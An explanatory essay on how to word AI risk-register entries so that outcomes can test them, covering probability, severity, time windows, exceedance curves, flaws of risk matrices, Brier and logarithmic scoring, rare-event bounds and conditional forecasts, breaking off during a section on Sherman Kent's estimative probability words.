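# Stating AI Risks So That Outcomes Can Test Them: Probability, Severity and Timeframe in Risk Registers

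## What a risk register records and what it often leaves out

A risk register is a maintained list of risks, each with a rating and usually an owner and planned measures. Risk registers come from industry and public administration. An oil company may keep one for its wells, a builder for a bridge, and a ministry for floods and epidemics. Some registers now include AI, and the companies that develop AI publish documents that serve part of the same purpose.

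The content of an entry varies. IADC Lexicon's *Risk Register*, a page in a drilling-industry glossary, collects several official definitions. The barest is a "record of information about identified risks". In a definition written for oil and gas wells, an entry typically includes descriptions of the risk and the action, the responsible party, a due date for finishing the action, and the action's status. An association of oil and gas producers adds likelihood, potential consequences and a ranking. None of the definitions includes a date by which the risk itself might come about.

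Governments, survey organisations and companies all keep something like a risk register for AI. Governments add AI to national lists, as the UK does in its National Risk Register. Survey organisations ask experts to score or rank risks and publish the ranking, which has ratings but no owners or planned measures. Companies that build the most advanced models publish frontier safety frameworks, which are policies on severe risks from those models. According to the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, Anthropic and OpenAI published the first of these frameworks in late 2023, and more than a dozen firms have since published one.

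A framework differs from an ordinary register because it centres on capability thresholds, which are levels of model ability that trigger extra safeguards. One of Meta's examples is "PhD level proficiency in biology", in a scenario where that ability could help someone develop a biological weapon. If a model reaches the threshold, the company must carry out a closer assessment and put stronger protections in place. The Forum values this "if-then" structure for risks that have not yet materialised. It lets a company promise a response without estimating how likely the harm is or when it might occur. The Forum also says that risk estimates for frontier AI are more qualitative than those in nuclear engineering, where analysts can often use the past failure rates of components.

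Organisations keep risk registers mainly to guide action. *Risk management* (Standards Malaysia, 2021) is the Malaysian edition of IEC 31010:2019, a handbook of risk assessment techniques from the International Electrotechnical Commission. It describes registers as a way to track risk treatments, compare risks in one format, set priorities and inform top management. It also warns that registers' apparent ease of use can give people misplaced confidence in the information.

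### What ISO 31000 asks for

Much of the vocabulary comes from ISO 31000:2018, a short set of guidelines from the International Organization for Standardization (ISO), whose British edition is BSI's *Risk management* (2018). The standard defines risk as the "effect of uncertainty on objectives", which is broader than everyday usage because the effect can be good as well as bad. An event is an occurrence or a change in circumstances, a consequence is the outcome of an event affecting objectives, and likelihood is the "chance of something happening".

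ISO chose the word "likelihood" for its breadth. A note to the definition says that likelihood can be determined objectively or subjectively, and described "using general terms or mathematically". *Probability* (2009), an entry in the IEC's online dictionary Electropedia, defines its term more narrowly, as a real number between 0 and 1. ISO 31000 therefore allows people to describe a likelihood as "high" without giving a probability.

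ISO 31000 is even less specific about time. Its note on likelihood mentions "a frequency over a given time period" only as an example of a mathematical description. It also lists "time-related factors" among the things to consider when an organisation sets its risk criteria, identifies risks and analyses them. An organisation could consider these factors, record a likelihood with no time period, and still have followed the guidelines. The guidelines are more specific about treatment plans, which should include the expected start and finish times for each action. ISO 31000 recommends that organisations document and report the process and its outcomes, but it does not specify a register.

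ISO's *Risk management* (2021), the final draft of the newer vocabulary published a year later as ISO 31073, drops the words "over a given time period" from the note on likelihood and refers the reader to separate entries for probability and frequency. ISO is also preparing a third edition of ISO 31000. Its *Risk management* project page lists that edition at the committee-draft stage, so the wording may still change.

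The IEC handbook, the only item in ISO 31000's bibliography, gives firmer advice. It recommends stating the time period and the population whenever anyone expresses a likelihood, in words or in numbers, and defining descriptive terms such as "highly likely". Its example is a supplier with a 5% chance of failing to deliver. The figure is vague because a reader cannot tell whether it means 5% of suppliers or 5% of projects, or over what period. A better version gives the probability that one or more suppliers fail a project within the next two months (1% of projects) and within six months (3%).

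In the Standards Malaysia edition, the sample likelihood scale, which the IEC left incomplete on purpose, mixes probability with timing. Its top rating, "Likely", means that people expect the event within weeks. Its bottom rating, "Remotely possible", means that the event is theoretically possible but extremely unlikely. An event that is almost certain to happen, but in eight years' time, has no obvious place on the scale.

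Two documents adapt general risk management to AI: ISO/IEC 23894:2023 and the AI Risk Management Framework of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum et al., 2026) describes the ISO/IEC standard as sharing the high-level structure of ISO 31000, and classes it among standards that mainly address narrow AI systems. In its framework, NIST asks organisations to specify why they are developing a system, its features and requirements, who has a stake in it and which settings matter. NIST's 2024 profile for generative AI adds monitoring after release and, under specified conditions, outside assessors. These additions improve the description of the system and its surroundings, but they do not specify how to word a likelihood.

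Ziosi and colleagues prefer a different definition of risk, from the safety guide ISO/IEC Guide 51, which combines the probability of harm with its severity. This definition is a more useful starting point for AI disasters because both quantities concern harm.

### An entry nobody can mark right or wrong

Take an invented entry: "AI-enabled cyber attack: high". It looks like a claim about the world, and most readers would feel they had learned something from it. Someone who came back later to see whether it was right would have to ask:

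- What makes an attack AI-enabled? A criminal who has a chatbot correct the spelling in a fraudulent email has used AI. So has one whose software agent finds a flaw, writes the code to exploit it and moves through the network unaided.
- Whose systems count, and does the attack have to succeed? An attempt that a spam filter stops is still an attempt.
- High what? The word could describe the likelihood, the damage, or a cell in a risk matrix, the grid that places risks by bands of likelihood and impact.
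- How much damage is enough?
- By when?
- With which defences in place? Practitioners speak of "inherent" risk, with the controls that can fail assumed to fail, and "residual" risk, with controls working as intended. The IEC finds both terms hard to define unambiguously and advises people always to state their assumptions about controls.

Suppose a company files the entry in January 2027 and an auditor reviews it two years later. If there have been thousands of small frauds and nothing worse, the author can say that "high" referred to frequency. If one attack has shut a port for a week, the author can claim to have been right. If nothing has happened, the author can say that "high" described the impact, that the danger still lies ahead, or that the company's defences worked. A hostile auditor can call the entry alarmist in the last case and too vague to help in the other two. Both may be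 arguing honestly, because the entry doesn't contain enough information to settle the matter.

The IEC notes that different people often give the same risk very different ratings in a matrix, and that the rating depends on how the risk is described. If an analyst splits "AI-enabled cyber attack" into ten narrower scenarios, each will have a lower likelihood than the whole. The risk could then drop from "high" to "medium" because the analyst was more thorough.

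### Probability, severity, time window and confidence

A more useful version of the entry, with invented figures, might read: "Between 1 January and 31 December 2027, at least one cyber attack causes losses of £100 million or more to organisations in the UK, with an AI agent carrying out the intrusion without step-by-step human direction. Probability: 10 to 20%. Confidence: low, because victims rarely publish their losses." The entry still needs rules about who measures the losses and who decides doubtful cases, but a reader can now examine its timeframe, severity, probability and confidence separately.

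Probability is the chance, stated as a number or numerical range, that a defined event happens within a defined window. Under Electropedia's definition, a probability can express either a long-run frequency or a degree of belief. For an AI disaster without precedent, an analyst may only be able to offer a degree of belief, but that number is still useful because a scoring rule can later measure how far it was from what happened.

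Severity is the amount of harm an event does, measured in units such as deaths or money, and is separate from its likelihood. According to the Frontier Model Forum, an event counts as catastrophic in the UK register if it causes more than 1,000 deaths or tens of billions of pounds of economic damage. AI developers have no standard numerical definition of their own. The probability depends on the threshold chosen, because an attack that costs at least £1 million is much more likely than one that costs at least £10 billion. If a register gives a single rating for "cyber attack", readers can't tell which of these the author meant.

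Multiplying the two quantities does not solve this. A 50% chance of losing £1 million and a 1-in-20,000 chance of losing £10 billion both come to an expected loss of £500,000, but a company that could absorb the £1 million out of its ordinary budget might not survive losing £10 billion. The IEC makes the same objection, that a simple product erases the difference between rare disasters and frequent small losses.

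The time window is the start and end dates to which a probability applies. Without one, a percentage has no fixed meaning. If an event has the same independent chance *p* of happening in each period, the chance that it happens at least once in *n* periods is 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ. A 1% chance every two months is 2.97% over six months, which matches the IEC's supplier example. A 10% chance per year is about 65% over ten years, while a 10% chance per decade is only about 1% per year. Two experts who both say "10%" may therefore disagree tenfold about the annual risk without noticing. A constant chance is a doubtful assumption for AI because models and defences both change quickly, which is another reason to record the dates instead of leaving readers to convert.

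A risk register can define a timeframe by how long the hazard lasts instead of by calendar dates. The UK's Office for Product Safety and Standards (OPSS, 2021), for example, ties the probability of harm to the hazard's expected duration. For an AI model, that might mean the period from its release to its withdrawal, although an outsider could check such a statement only after learning both dates.

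Confidence is a rating of how good the evidence behind a probability is, and it is stated separately from the probability. Two analysts may each put an event at 10%, one after counting incidents over many years and the other after an afternoon's thought. ISO 31000 lists "sensitivity and confidence levels" separately from likelihood, and BSI's *Risk management* (2022), the British edition of the newer vocabulary, defines uncertainty in terms of "deficiency of information". Registers often blur probability and confidence, and an analyst with thin evidence may mark a risk "low" when "10%, on weak evidence" would be more accurate. The distinction matters because low probability is a reason to spend money elsewhere, while low confidence is often a reason to find out more.

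### Registers for planning and registers that predict

Many risk registers are made for planning, so it would be unfair to judge them as sets of forecasts. They record which dangers to prepare for, who is responsible and whether the work is on schedule. A rough ranking of risks may be enough for that purpose. A hospital can decide to keep offline copies of its records without settling whether the chance of an attack this year is 8% or 15%. Such a register should be judged by how well people prepared, and if a risk never comes about, that does not show the preparation was a mistake.

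There are also good reasons to be wary of numbers. ISO concedes in BSI's edition of ISO 31000 that highly uncertain events can be difficult to quantify, especially those with severe consequences. The IEC accepts that estimating a valid magnitude is impossible for some systemic problems. Ziosi and colleagues warn that quantitative scores can compress uncertainty and create a false sense of precision, and they cite loss of control over AI as a risk with no relevant historical data.

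These objections count against false precision, most of which can be avoided by giving a wide range and stating low confidence in it. Using a word such as "high" instead does not solve the problem, because the word still rests on somebody's estimate and still influences where money and attention go. The keepers of a planning register make predictions whenever they rank one risk above another partly on likelihood. They can reasonably claim that prediction is not the register's main purpose, but they should tell readers so, since outsiders will otherwise quote the ratings as forecasts.

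The two uses also call for different record-keeping. A good planning register changes often. The IEC advises people who keep one to list treatments as controls once they are in place, to add new risks continually and to remove risks that no longer exist. A register used for prediction must keep its old entries unchanged and dated so that people can compare them with events. An organisation can do both by saving a dated copy of the register before each revision.

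A risk estimate is also harder to test when people act on it. Suppose a company puts the chance of a serious breach at 20%, spends heavily on defences because of that figure, and suffers no breach. The estimate may have been sound for the company as it was before the spending. The author can account for this by adding a condition, such as "20% if the new defences are not running by June". But if the defences are running by then, the outcome can't show whether the 20% was right.

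## What makes a risk statement checkable

A risk statement is checkable if an outsider can later tell whether the event happened and can score the probability. An author can avoid most of the arguments over an entry like "AI-enabled cyber attack: high" by writing it in the form "the probability that harm of at least size *x* occurs between two dates, given stated conditions, is *p*."

The form also needs resolution criteria, which are rules written in advance that define the event, name the source used to check whether it happened, and name who decides doubtful cases. Without them, two people can agree on every number in an entry and still disagree about whether £90 million of confirmed losses plus a disputed insurance claim reaches a £100 million threshold.

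### Filling in the form

*Notes on Risk Assessment, I* (Rougier, 2016) defines terms for people who assess risks. It fixes a hazard, a time interval and a policy before defining risk. The policy is whatever people do to reduce the risk, which may be nothing beyond what they already do. In the fixed form, the policy is one of the stated conditions.

The size *x* needs a unit that somebody can count. Rougier separates harm, which people care about, from loss, a measurable substitute for it. Doctors similarly measure a patient's cholesterol because quality of life is harder to measure. Money is a convenient substitute because losses from different events and hazards can be added together. It doesn't capture things like public outrage, so Rougier wants assessors to adjust for those openly after the calculation.

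The author must also say whether *x* is the size of one event or the total for the whole period. *Problems with Risk Matrices Using Ordinal Scales* (2021) gives an example with two fuel leaks. One spills an ounce five times an hour, and the other spills ten pounds once a week. Over a week, the small leak loses 840 ounces, or 52.5 pounds, more than five times as much as the large one. Yet a US military standard ranks the ten-pound spill higher because it rates the severity of each event separately. Frauds committed with AI could raise the same problem, since thousands of small thefts may cost more than a single widely reported attack.

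A register entry needs to specify two periods. Logan, Aven and colleagues, in *The role of time in risk and risk analysis*, distinguish the period in which the event may happen from the period afterwards in which its consequences count. Their example is Hurricane Maria, which hit Puerto Rico in 2017. They count 534 excess deaths after one month and 1,654 after six, because damaged infrastructure and disrupted services kept causing deaths. If a register sets its threshold at 1,000 deaths, the hurricane falls below it at one month and well above it at six. An attack on a hospital network or a power grid could cause similarly delayed deaths.

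### Several thresholds make a curve

A single threshold won't suit every reader. An insurer may care about losses above £10 million and a finance ministry about losses above £10 billion. The author can serve both by giving a probability for each of several thresholds.

The method goes back at least to *On The Quantitative Definition of Risk* (Kaplan and Garrick, 1981), which describes risk analysis as answering three questions: what can happen, how likely it is, and what the consequences would be. The answers form a list of scenarios, each with a probability and an amount of damage. The analyst sorts the scenarios from least to most damaging and adds up the probabilities from the bottom of the list. The table below uses invented figures to show this for the largest AI-enabled attack on UK organisations in 2027.

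| Loss from the year's largest attack | Probability | Probability of at least the lower figure |
|---|---|---|
| £10 million to £100 million | 25% | 40% |
| £100 million to £1 billion | 12% | 15% |
| £1 billion to £10 billion | 2.7% | 3% |
| £10 billion or more | 0.3% | 0.3% |

The remaining 60% is the chance that no attack costs £10 million or more. The right-hand column is an exceedance curve, which shows the probability that losses reach or exceed each threshold. Each row is a checkable statement. The probabilities cannot rise as the threshold rises, so someone who gives 3% for losses of at least £1 billion and 5% for losses of at least £10 billion has made a mistake.

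Critics of the Reactor Safety Study, a 1975 US government report on nuclear power, complained that no list of scenarios is ever complete. Kaplan and Garrick answer by adding a row for "other" scenarios and giving it a probability like any other row. This is useful for AI, where the worst event in a given year may well be one that nobody had listed. The row is checkable only if it specifies the harm, for instance "any other event in which an AI system causes losses of £100 million", rather than just covering "surprises".

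An analyst who is unsure of a risk curve can show this by drawing several. The chance of a £100 million loss might be 5% on the lowest curve and 25% on the highest. If the analyst thinks those two curves are equally plausible, the probability to score is the average, 15%. Publishing a single figure along with the range helps, because otherwise the scorer has to guess which number the author meant.

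Summarizing the curve as a single number loses information. The area under a curve of total losses, for example, equals the expected loss. Rougier illustrates this with a hazard that has a 70% chance of causing one loss of exactly £13 million, for which the area and the expected loss are both £9.1 million. But the expected loss does not distinguish rare disasters from frequent small losses. For any single summary number, Rougier is confident of being able to build two curves that share it but that most people would not regard as equally bad.

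### Converting between time windows

Registers, surveys and company documents use different time windows, so a reader has to convert their probabilities to compare them. If the yearly chance *p* is constant and independent from year to year, the formula given earlier puts the chance of at least one event in *T* years at 1 − (1 − *p*)^*T*. At 5% a year, the chance of no event in five years is 0.95^5, or about 77%, so the chance of at least one is about 23%. Multiplying 5% by five gives 25%, which is close, but over thirty years the same shortcut gives an impossible 150% instead of the correct 79%.

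A chance *P* over *T* years corresponds to an annual chance of 1 − (1 − *P*)^(1/*T*), so a 50% chance over ten years is about 6.7% a year.

Sometimes the source gives a rate, such as "two incidents a year", rather than a probability. For events that arrive at random at a constant rate λ, Rougier calculates the probability of at least one event in a window of length *T* as 1 − e^(−λ*T*). An average of two incidents a year therefore means an 86% chance of at least one in any given year. Rougier also warns that the popular formula "probability × impact" gives the expected loss only when the chance of more than one event in the window is negligible. By Rougier's test, a rate of one event every five years meets this condition over one year but not over two.

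The yearly formula can be badly wrong if the chance changes from year to year, as it probably will for AI. Suppose the chance is 2% this year and doubles each year, to 4%, 8%, 16% and 32%. The chance of at least one event in five years is then 51%, but applying the formula to this year's 2% would give less than 10%.

The formula also assumes that the author knows the rate. Suppose an analyst says 5% a year because there is an even chance that the event is impossible and an even chance that it has a 10% yearly probability. The formula gives 64% over twenty years, but the analyst's beliefs imply only 44%, because a longer wait adds no risk if the event is impossible. Disputes about AI disasters often involve this kind of uncertainty about whether a given disaster can happen at all. An author who cares about two time windows should therefore give a probability for each.

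A risk statement can define its window by units of activity, such as flight-hours, instead of calendar time. Ziosi and colleagues cite an aviation rule that failures which would prevent safe flight and landing should have a probability of no more than one in a billion per flight-hour. For a fleet that flies ten million hours a year, a risk at that limit is about 1% a year. UK nuclear regulators treat a risk of death above one in 10,000 per plant-year as unacceptable, and one below one in a million as broadly acceptable. Anyone who knows the number of hours flown or plants operating can work out how many events to expect. AI companies' capability thresholds have no equivalent unit, so readers cannot make that calculation from them.

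### What a risk matrix destroys

Many registers merge likelihood and severity into one coloured cell. Suppose a risk matrix has a boundary between likelihood bands at 25% and a severity band that runs from $10 million to $100 million. One project has a 24% chance of losing $90 million, and another has a 26% chance of losing $11 million. Both fall in the same severity band, but the first is in the lower likelihood band, so the matrix may rate it as the smaller risk. But the first project's expected loss is $21.6 million, over seven times the second's $2.86 million.

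Moving the boundary would not solve the more general problem that Cox (2008) identifies in *What's Wrong with Risk Matrices?* Typical matrices can correctly and unambiguously compare only a small fraction of randomly chosen pairs of hazards, for example under 10%. They can also give identical ratings to very different risks, and higher ratings to smaller risks than to larger ones.

Eight to Late's *Cox’s risk matrix theorem and its implications for project risk management* (2009) explains this geometrically. On a graph of probability against impact, all the points with the same expected loss lie on a downward-sloping curve, because a larger impact needs a smaller probability to balance it. The edges of a matrix's cells are horizontal and vertical, so the curves must cut across the cells. As a result, some points in a higher-rated cell will have a lower expected loss than some points in a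 neighbouring lower-rated one.

Cox asks what could still be saved, and proposes three modest requirements:

- Every risk in a red cell should be larger than every risk in a green one.
- A small increase in probability and impact should not turn a risk from green to red without passing through another colour.
- Equal risks should get the same colour, at least at the extremes.

On a three-by-three grid with three colours, only one colouring meets all the conditions. The left column and the bottom row are green, the top right cell is red and everything else is yellow. The lowest likelihood band runs down to zero, so it always contains some tiny risks, and the whole band has to be green however severe the impact, which is awkward for anyone worried about rare disasters.

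The matrix does worst when likely events tend to be mild and unlikely ones severe. For example, a two-by-two grid might score frequency and severity from 0 to 1 and split each scale at 0.5. If every hazard's frequency and severity add up to 0.75, a hazard with frequency 0.65 and severity 0.10 is rated "medium" because its frequency is high, though the product of the two is only 0.065. A hazard with frequency 0.35 and severity 0.40 is rated "low", even though its product is 0.14. Except at the boundaries, every "medium" hazard in this example has a smaller product than every "low" one. Cox calls such matrices "worse than useless" because ranking the hazards at random would be more accurate.

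How often this happens in practice is less clear. In *Can Public Health Risk Assessment Using Risk Matrices Be Misleading?*, Vatanpour, Hrudey and Dinu (2015) applied a matrix to twelve infections that can spread through donated blood, using Canadian data. Severity and frequency had the strong negative correlation that Cox warns about. Risks in the "low" band differed by a factor of 1,000, but the real infections did not produce a reversed ranking between bands. Reversals appeared only after they added hypothetical infections generated from a curve fitted to the data. They concluded that matrices should inform decisions but not determine them, which seems fair for a tool meant to start a conversation. A matrix is a poor record of predictions, however, because nobody can recover a probability from a rating of "medium".

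*Risk assessment at AGI companies* (2023) strongly recommends that companies trying to build artificial general intelligence use risk matrices, while acknowledging that the resulting rankings can mislead. Where likelihood is too uncertain, it suggests rating vulnerability instead. That may help a company decide what to fix, but it removes the likelihood estimate, which is the part of the entry that an outcome could test.

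A matrix with numbers on both axes can still mislead if the numbers describe different events. Rougier describes a "reasonable worst case" version that plots the chance of at least one event of any size against the loss in a 95th-percentile event. (UK government planners define the phrase differently.) In the invented table above, the chance of an attack costing at least £10 million is 40%. If the worst 5% of such attacks cost at least £1.5 billion, the chance of a loss that large is 5% of 40%, or 2%. A reader who sees "40%" beside "£1.5 billion" could easily think the chance is 40%.

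An organisation can keep both the numbers and the colours. Rougier advises that each group of experts assess the whole curve for its hazard, and that one person then summarise all the curves in the same way. The matrix is drawn from the curves, which stay on record.

### Testing one entry and testing twenty

A single outcome can refute only a probability of 0% or 100%. Suppose an entry lists the probability of an attack as 10%. Events with that probability should happen one time in ten, so neither an attack nor the absence of one would show whether the estimate was right.

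A single year's outcome is still evidence about which estimate is better. If one analyst put the probability of an attack that year at 1% and another put it at 20%, an attack favours the second by 20 to 1, because the second thought it twenty times as likely. A year without an attack favours the first, but only by 99 to 80. In general, even if people who are sceptical of rare disasters are right, each year without one gives them only a little support, and they need many such years to build a strong case.

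A set of entries allows a stronger test. If a register contains 20 independent entries at 5% each, the expected number of events is one. The binomial distribution gives the chance of each possible count:

| Events among 20 entries rated 5% | Chance |
|---|---|
| 0 | 35.8% |
| 1 | 37.7% |
| 2 | 18.9% |
| 3 | 6.0% |
| 4 or more | 1.6% |

If four of the events happen, either the author was unlucky or the probabilities were too low, and the second explanation looks much better.

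The test is also weak at detecting understated probabilities. If the true probabilities were 10%, twice what the author wrote, four or more events would still occur only 13% of the time, so an auditor who waited for four would usually miss the error. The test is no better at detecting overstated probabilities, because a count of zero is quite likely even when 5% is correct. More entries make the test more reliable. With 100 independent entries at 5%, there would be no events only about 0.6% of the time, and 11 or more only about 1.1% of the time. If the true figure were 10%, there would be 11 or more about 42% of the time.

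The same principle applies when entries have different probabilities, as they do in most registers. The expected number of events is the sum of the probabilities, so ten entries at 5%, six at 20% and four at 50% should produce 3.7 events on average. The auditor should also check each group separately, since a register that gives unlikely events too high a probability and likely ones too low a probability can still have the right total if the errors offset each other.

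The assumption most likely to fail is that the events are independent, because AI risks have common causes, such as a flaw in a model that thousands of companies use. Suppose 10% of years are bad, and each of the 20 events has a 32% chance of happening in a bad year and a 2% chance in any other year. The average is still 5%, so every entry is correct. But four or more events now occur in about 9% of years, nearly six times as often as if they were independent. Rows on the same exceedance curve are an extreme case, because a single £2 billion attack makes three of them come true at once. An auditor should check whether a cluster of events was really one event before treating it as proof of bad forecasting.

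The auditor must also choose the entries before looking at the outcomes, so that the test fairly includes warnings of disasters that didn't happen. After a disaster, people look back to see who predicted it, which favors anyone who predicts disaster every year. Statisticians call this problem the forecaster's dilemma. According to *Forecaster's Dilemma* (2015), even a scoring rule that normally rewards honest forecasts stops doing so when forecasts are compared only on the extreme events that occurred.

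### Brier and logarithmic scores

Counting how many of the listed events happened shows whether the probabilities were too high or too low overall, but not whether the analyst could tell likely events from unlikely ones. An analyst who gives every entry the average probability can pass this test without knowing which risks are more likely than others.

Scoring rules measure both. The best known is the Brier score, which *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability* (Brier, 1950) introduced for weather forecasts. It codes each outcome as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not, then averages the squared differences between the probabilities and the outcomes. The logarithmic score averages the negative logarithm of the probability that the forecaster gave to what actually happened. Lower is better for both scores.

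Suppose three analysts, Ellis, Khan and Moore, rate the same five events, and only the fifth happens.

| Analyst | Probabilities for the five events | Brier score | Logarithmic score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ellis | 5%, 5%, 20%, 20%, 70% | 0.035 | 0.18 |
| Khan | 20% for each | 0.160 | 0.50 |
| Moore | 1% for each | 0.196 | 0.93 |

Ellis's squared gaps are 0.0025 twice, 0.04 twice and 0.09, which add up to 0.175 and average 0.035. Khan correctly expected one event but scored much worse than Ellis because Khan did not know which it would be. Moore was nearly perfect on four events and very wrong on the fifth.

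*Calibration Scoring Rules for Practical Prediction Training* (2018) notes that, if the events are independent, the logarithmic score ranks forecasters by the probability they gave to the full set of actual outcomes. Ellis gave the five actual outcomes a combined probability of about 40%, Khan about 8% and Moore about 1%.

Both scores are proper, so forecasters get the best expected score by reporting what they believe. If the true probability is *p* and the forecast is *f*, the expected Brier score is (*f* − *p*)² + *p*(1 − *p*). The first term comes from the forecaster's error, and the second comes from the event itself, so no forecaster can remove it.

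Comparing Brier scores across registers is risky. *On misconceptions about the Brier score in binary prediction models* (2025) stresses that the expected score depends on the true probabilities even when the forecasts are perfect. A perfect forecaster scores 0.25 on average for coin tosses. For events with a 1% chance, a perfect forecaster scores about 0.01, and so does someone who always says 0%. A company's Brier score of 0.01 on its catastrophic risks might therefore reflect only that catastrophes are rare. It is more useful to compare the scores of people who rated the same events.

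For rare events, the two scores can also disagree about which of two wrong forecasts is better. Suppose the true probability is 0.1%, and one analyst says 0.3% while another says zero. The Brier score depends on the absolute gap, which is 0.2 percentage points for the first analyst and 0.1 for the second, so the analyst who said the event was impossible scores better on average. *Ranking earthquake forecasts using proper scoring rules* (2021) gives the general rule that, when the true probability is below one half, a forecast of zero gets a better Brier score on average than any forecast more than twice the true value. Under the logarithmic score, a forecast of zero gets an infinitely bad score if the event happens.

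The Brier score still gives the true probability the best expected score, and for ordinary risks it usually agrees with the logarithmic score. *The problem with the Brier score* therefore goes too far when it concludes from examples like this that nobody should use the Brier score to evaluate forecasts. For catastrophes the logarithmic score is better, because treating a possible disaster as impossible is the more dangerous mistake. But one careless 0% can wipe out a good record under the logarithmic score, so whoever runs the scoring should set a minimum probability beforehand.

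### Harms too rare to test

Neither score helps much if the event almost never happens. If a disaster has a yearly probability *q*, the chance of *n* quiet years in a row is (1 − *q*)^*n*. Such a run would be implausible, say less than 5% likely, if *q* were above about 3/*n*, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3.

Medical researchers call this the rule of three and use it for side effects that have not appeared in a trial. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* recommends it for samples of more than 30. For 30 years without a disaster, it gives an upper limit of about 10% a year, and for 100 years about 3%. Supporting a claim that the yearly chance is below 0.1% would take about 3,000 years without a disaster. The exact formula is better for short records. After four years without a disaster, it rules out only yearly probabilities above about 53%. *Statistical design considerations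 for pilot studies transitioning therapies* describes a formula that works for other levels of confidence. At 90%, the 3 becomes about 2.3, so the limits do not change much.

The limit is an upper bound, not an estimate. Drug safety regulators call for the rule, but *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* notes that it can make side effects nobody has observed look more frequent than they are. Four years without an AI catastrophe are compatible with a yearly chance of 50%, and also with one in a million. The record also has to be good enough to show an event if one happened. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* tells researchers to ask how thoroughly anyone looked, and the same question applies to cyber attacks that victims don't report.

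There is only one world to observe, so nobody can enlarge the sample for a global catastrophe the way a drug company can by enrolling more patients or a nuclear regulator can by combining the records of many plants.

Kaplan and Garrick saw more value in quiet years, calling the fact that a scenario has not happened yet "a perfectly good piece of evidence". An analyst can use Bayes' theorem to calculate how much this evidence should change an estimate. Suppose the analyst thinks a disaster is equally likely to have a yearly chance of 10% or 1%. The probability of ten years without the disaster is 35% in the first case and 90% in the second. After ten such years, the analyst should lower the probability of the 10% rate from 50% to about 28%, which lowers the estimate for the next year from 5.5% to 3.5%.

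The calculation is sound, but the answer depends heavily on the starting weights. Kaplan and Garrick also say that two rational people with identical evidence must reach the same probability. In disputes about AI, people who have read the same papers still start with very different weights, and a few uneventful years will not make their estimates agree.

A statement about the risk of a rare disaster can be easier to check if it includes precursor events, which are smaller, more frequent events that people would expect to see before or alongside the disaster. An analyst might reason that AI agents will break into critical infrastructure about twice a year and that each break-in has a 1 in 200 chance of causing a disaster, which gives a yearly risk of about 1%. No one can test the 1% within a decade, but they can test the claim about break-ins within a year. If the rate is two a year, the chance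 of six or more in a year is about 1.7%, so a year with six break-ins would be a good reason to revise the 1% upwards.

The 1 in 200 chance that a break-in escalates to a disaster is still a judgement. Harmless break-ins provide some evidence about it. After 100 of them without a disaster, the rule of three puts an upper limit of about 3% on the chance of escalation. But at two break-ins a year, that takes 50 years, and the resulting limit on disasters is 6% a year, the same as 50 years without a disaster would give. Tracking break-ins separately still helps, because changes in their rate show up early and escalation can be studied on its own, for instance in exercises on a copy of the network.

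Precursors can also let people who disagree about the risk of a disaster test their views sooner. If one expert gives a catastrophe by 2040 a 20% probability and another gives it 0.1%, each can state what they expect to see by 2028. They may expect the same things, in which case no early test will separate their views. Some disasters may also arrive without precursors, so a lack of smaller incidents is reassuring only if there is reason to think they would come first.

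### Warnings that prompt action

A warning is hard to score if people act on it, and their response may even make it false. Boeken, Zoeter and Mooij (2025), in *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions*, analyse this with a deliberately simple model of Covid-19. The government imposes social distancing if the forecast chance of many infections is above 50%. Distancing always prevents an outbreak, which is otherwise certain. Any forecast the forecaster could publish is therefore wrong. For example, a forecast of 90% leads to distancing and few infections, while a forecast of 10% leads to no distancing and many infections.

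Forecasters can avoid this problem by making conditional statements, which apply only if stated conditions hold. In the model, the forecaster can say that the chance of an outbreak is 100% without distancing and 0% with it. Both statements stay correct whatever the government does after reading them. Climate scientists similarly predict temperatures separately for several levels of future pollution. The earlier entry, "20% if the new defences are not running by June", needs only the addition of "and 4% if they are". If the company has the defences running by June, the scorer uses the 4%.

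This works only if the warning affects the outcome solely through the condition in the entry. If the same warning also makes staff more careful with passwords, the 20% and the 4% may both be too high. The author could add more conditions, but each combination would then occur less often, leaving fewer outcomes to test it against. Boeken and colleagues mention that some Covid forecasters instead kept the forecast window so short that new policies had no time to take effect. That approach suits a monthly forecast of fraud better than a ten-year forecast of catastrophe.

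Forecasters can sometimes improve their scores by giving false probabilities in conditional statements, because the outcome tests only the branch that comes about. Boeken and colleagues adapt an example in which a manager must choose between two options, one with a 50% chance of success and the other with 25%. The manager will pick whichever the forecaster rates higher. An honest forecaster sends the manager to the 50% option and gets an expected Brier score of 0.25 (lower is better). A forecaster who falsely rates that option at 20%, and honestly rates the other at 25%, gets a better expected score of about 0.19 but sends the manager to the worse option. The false 20% is never tested, because the manager doesn't choose the option it describes.

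Boeken and colleagues prove that ordinary scoring rules cannot prevent this in general. One remedy is to reward forecasters partly for how well the decision turns out. Another, from earlier work they cite, is to have several forecasters compete. The second is more practical for a one-off safety decision. A company can ask two people who don't report to each other to estimate both branches, and keep both sets of numbers.

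Untested branches matter particularly for AI companies because many now judge their models by marginal risk, the difference between the risk with the model and the risk under some baseline. Ziosi and colleagues point out that the companies use different baselines. Marginal risk can be stated as one conditional probability minus another, such as the chance of a biological attack if the company releases the model minus the chance if it does not. Only one of those conditions will occur, so no outcome can test the difference. A company can still publish both probabilities, and outsiders can score the one whose condition comes true.

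## How people read probability words: intelligence practice and experiments

Most risk registers give likelihoods in words, which must be turned into numbers before anyone can score them. US intelligence analysts ran into this problem in March 1951, when the Office of National Estimates, which prepared forecasts for senior officials, wrote that an attack on Yugoslavia that year "should be considered a serious possibility". Sherman Kent, who sat on the board that had agreed to the wording, recalls in *Words of Estimative Probability* (1964) that the head of the State Department's policy planning staff asked him what odds the board had in mind. Kent's own figure was 65%, but the planners had assumed something much lower. When Kent asked the other board members, their figures ran from about 20% to 80%.

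The estimate named an event and a year, so the main thing missing was a probability. No attack came in 1951, which favours a 20% forecast of an attack over an 80% one by four to one. But an auditor could not have graded the board on that result, because its members had agreed on a phrase that they interpreted differently.

### Kent's five bands

Kent and a colleague, Max Foster, first assigned numbers to 11 probability phrases, but the distinctions were finer than intelligence evidence could support. On the second attempt, they started from the numbers and defined five bands. "Almost certain" meant 93% (± about 6 points), "probable" 75% (±12), "chances about even" 50% (±10), "probably not" 30% (±10) and "almost certainly not" 7% (±5). The bands leave a gap between 12% and 20%, so a 15% risk has no phrase.

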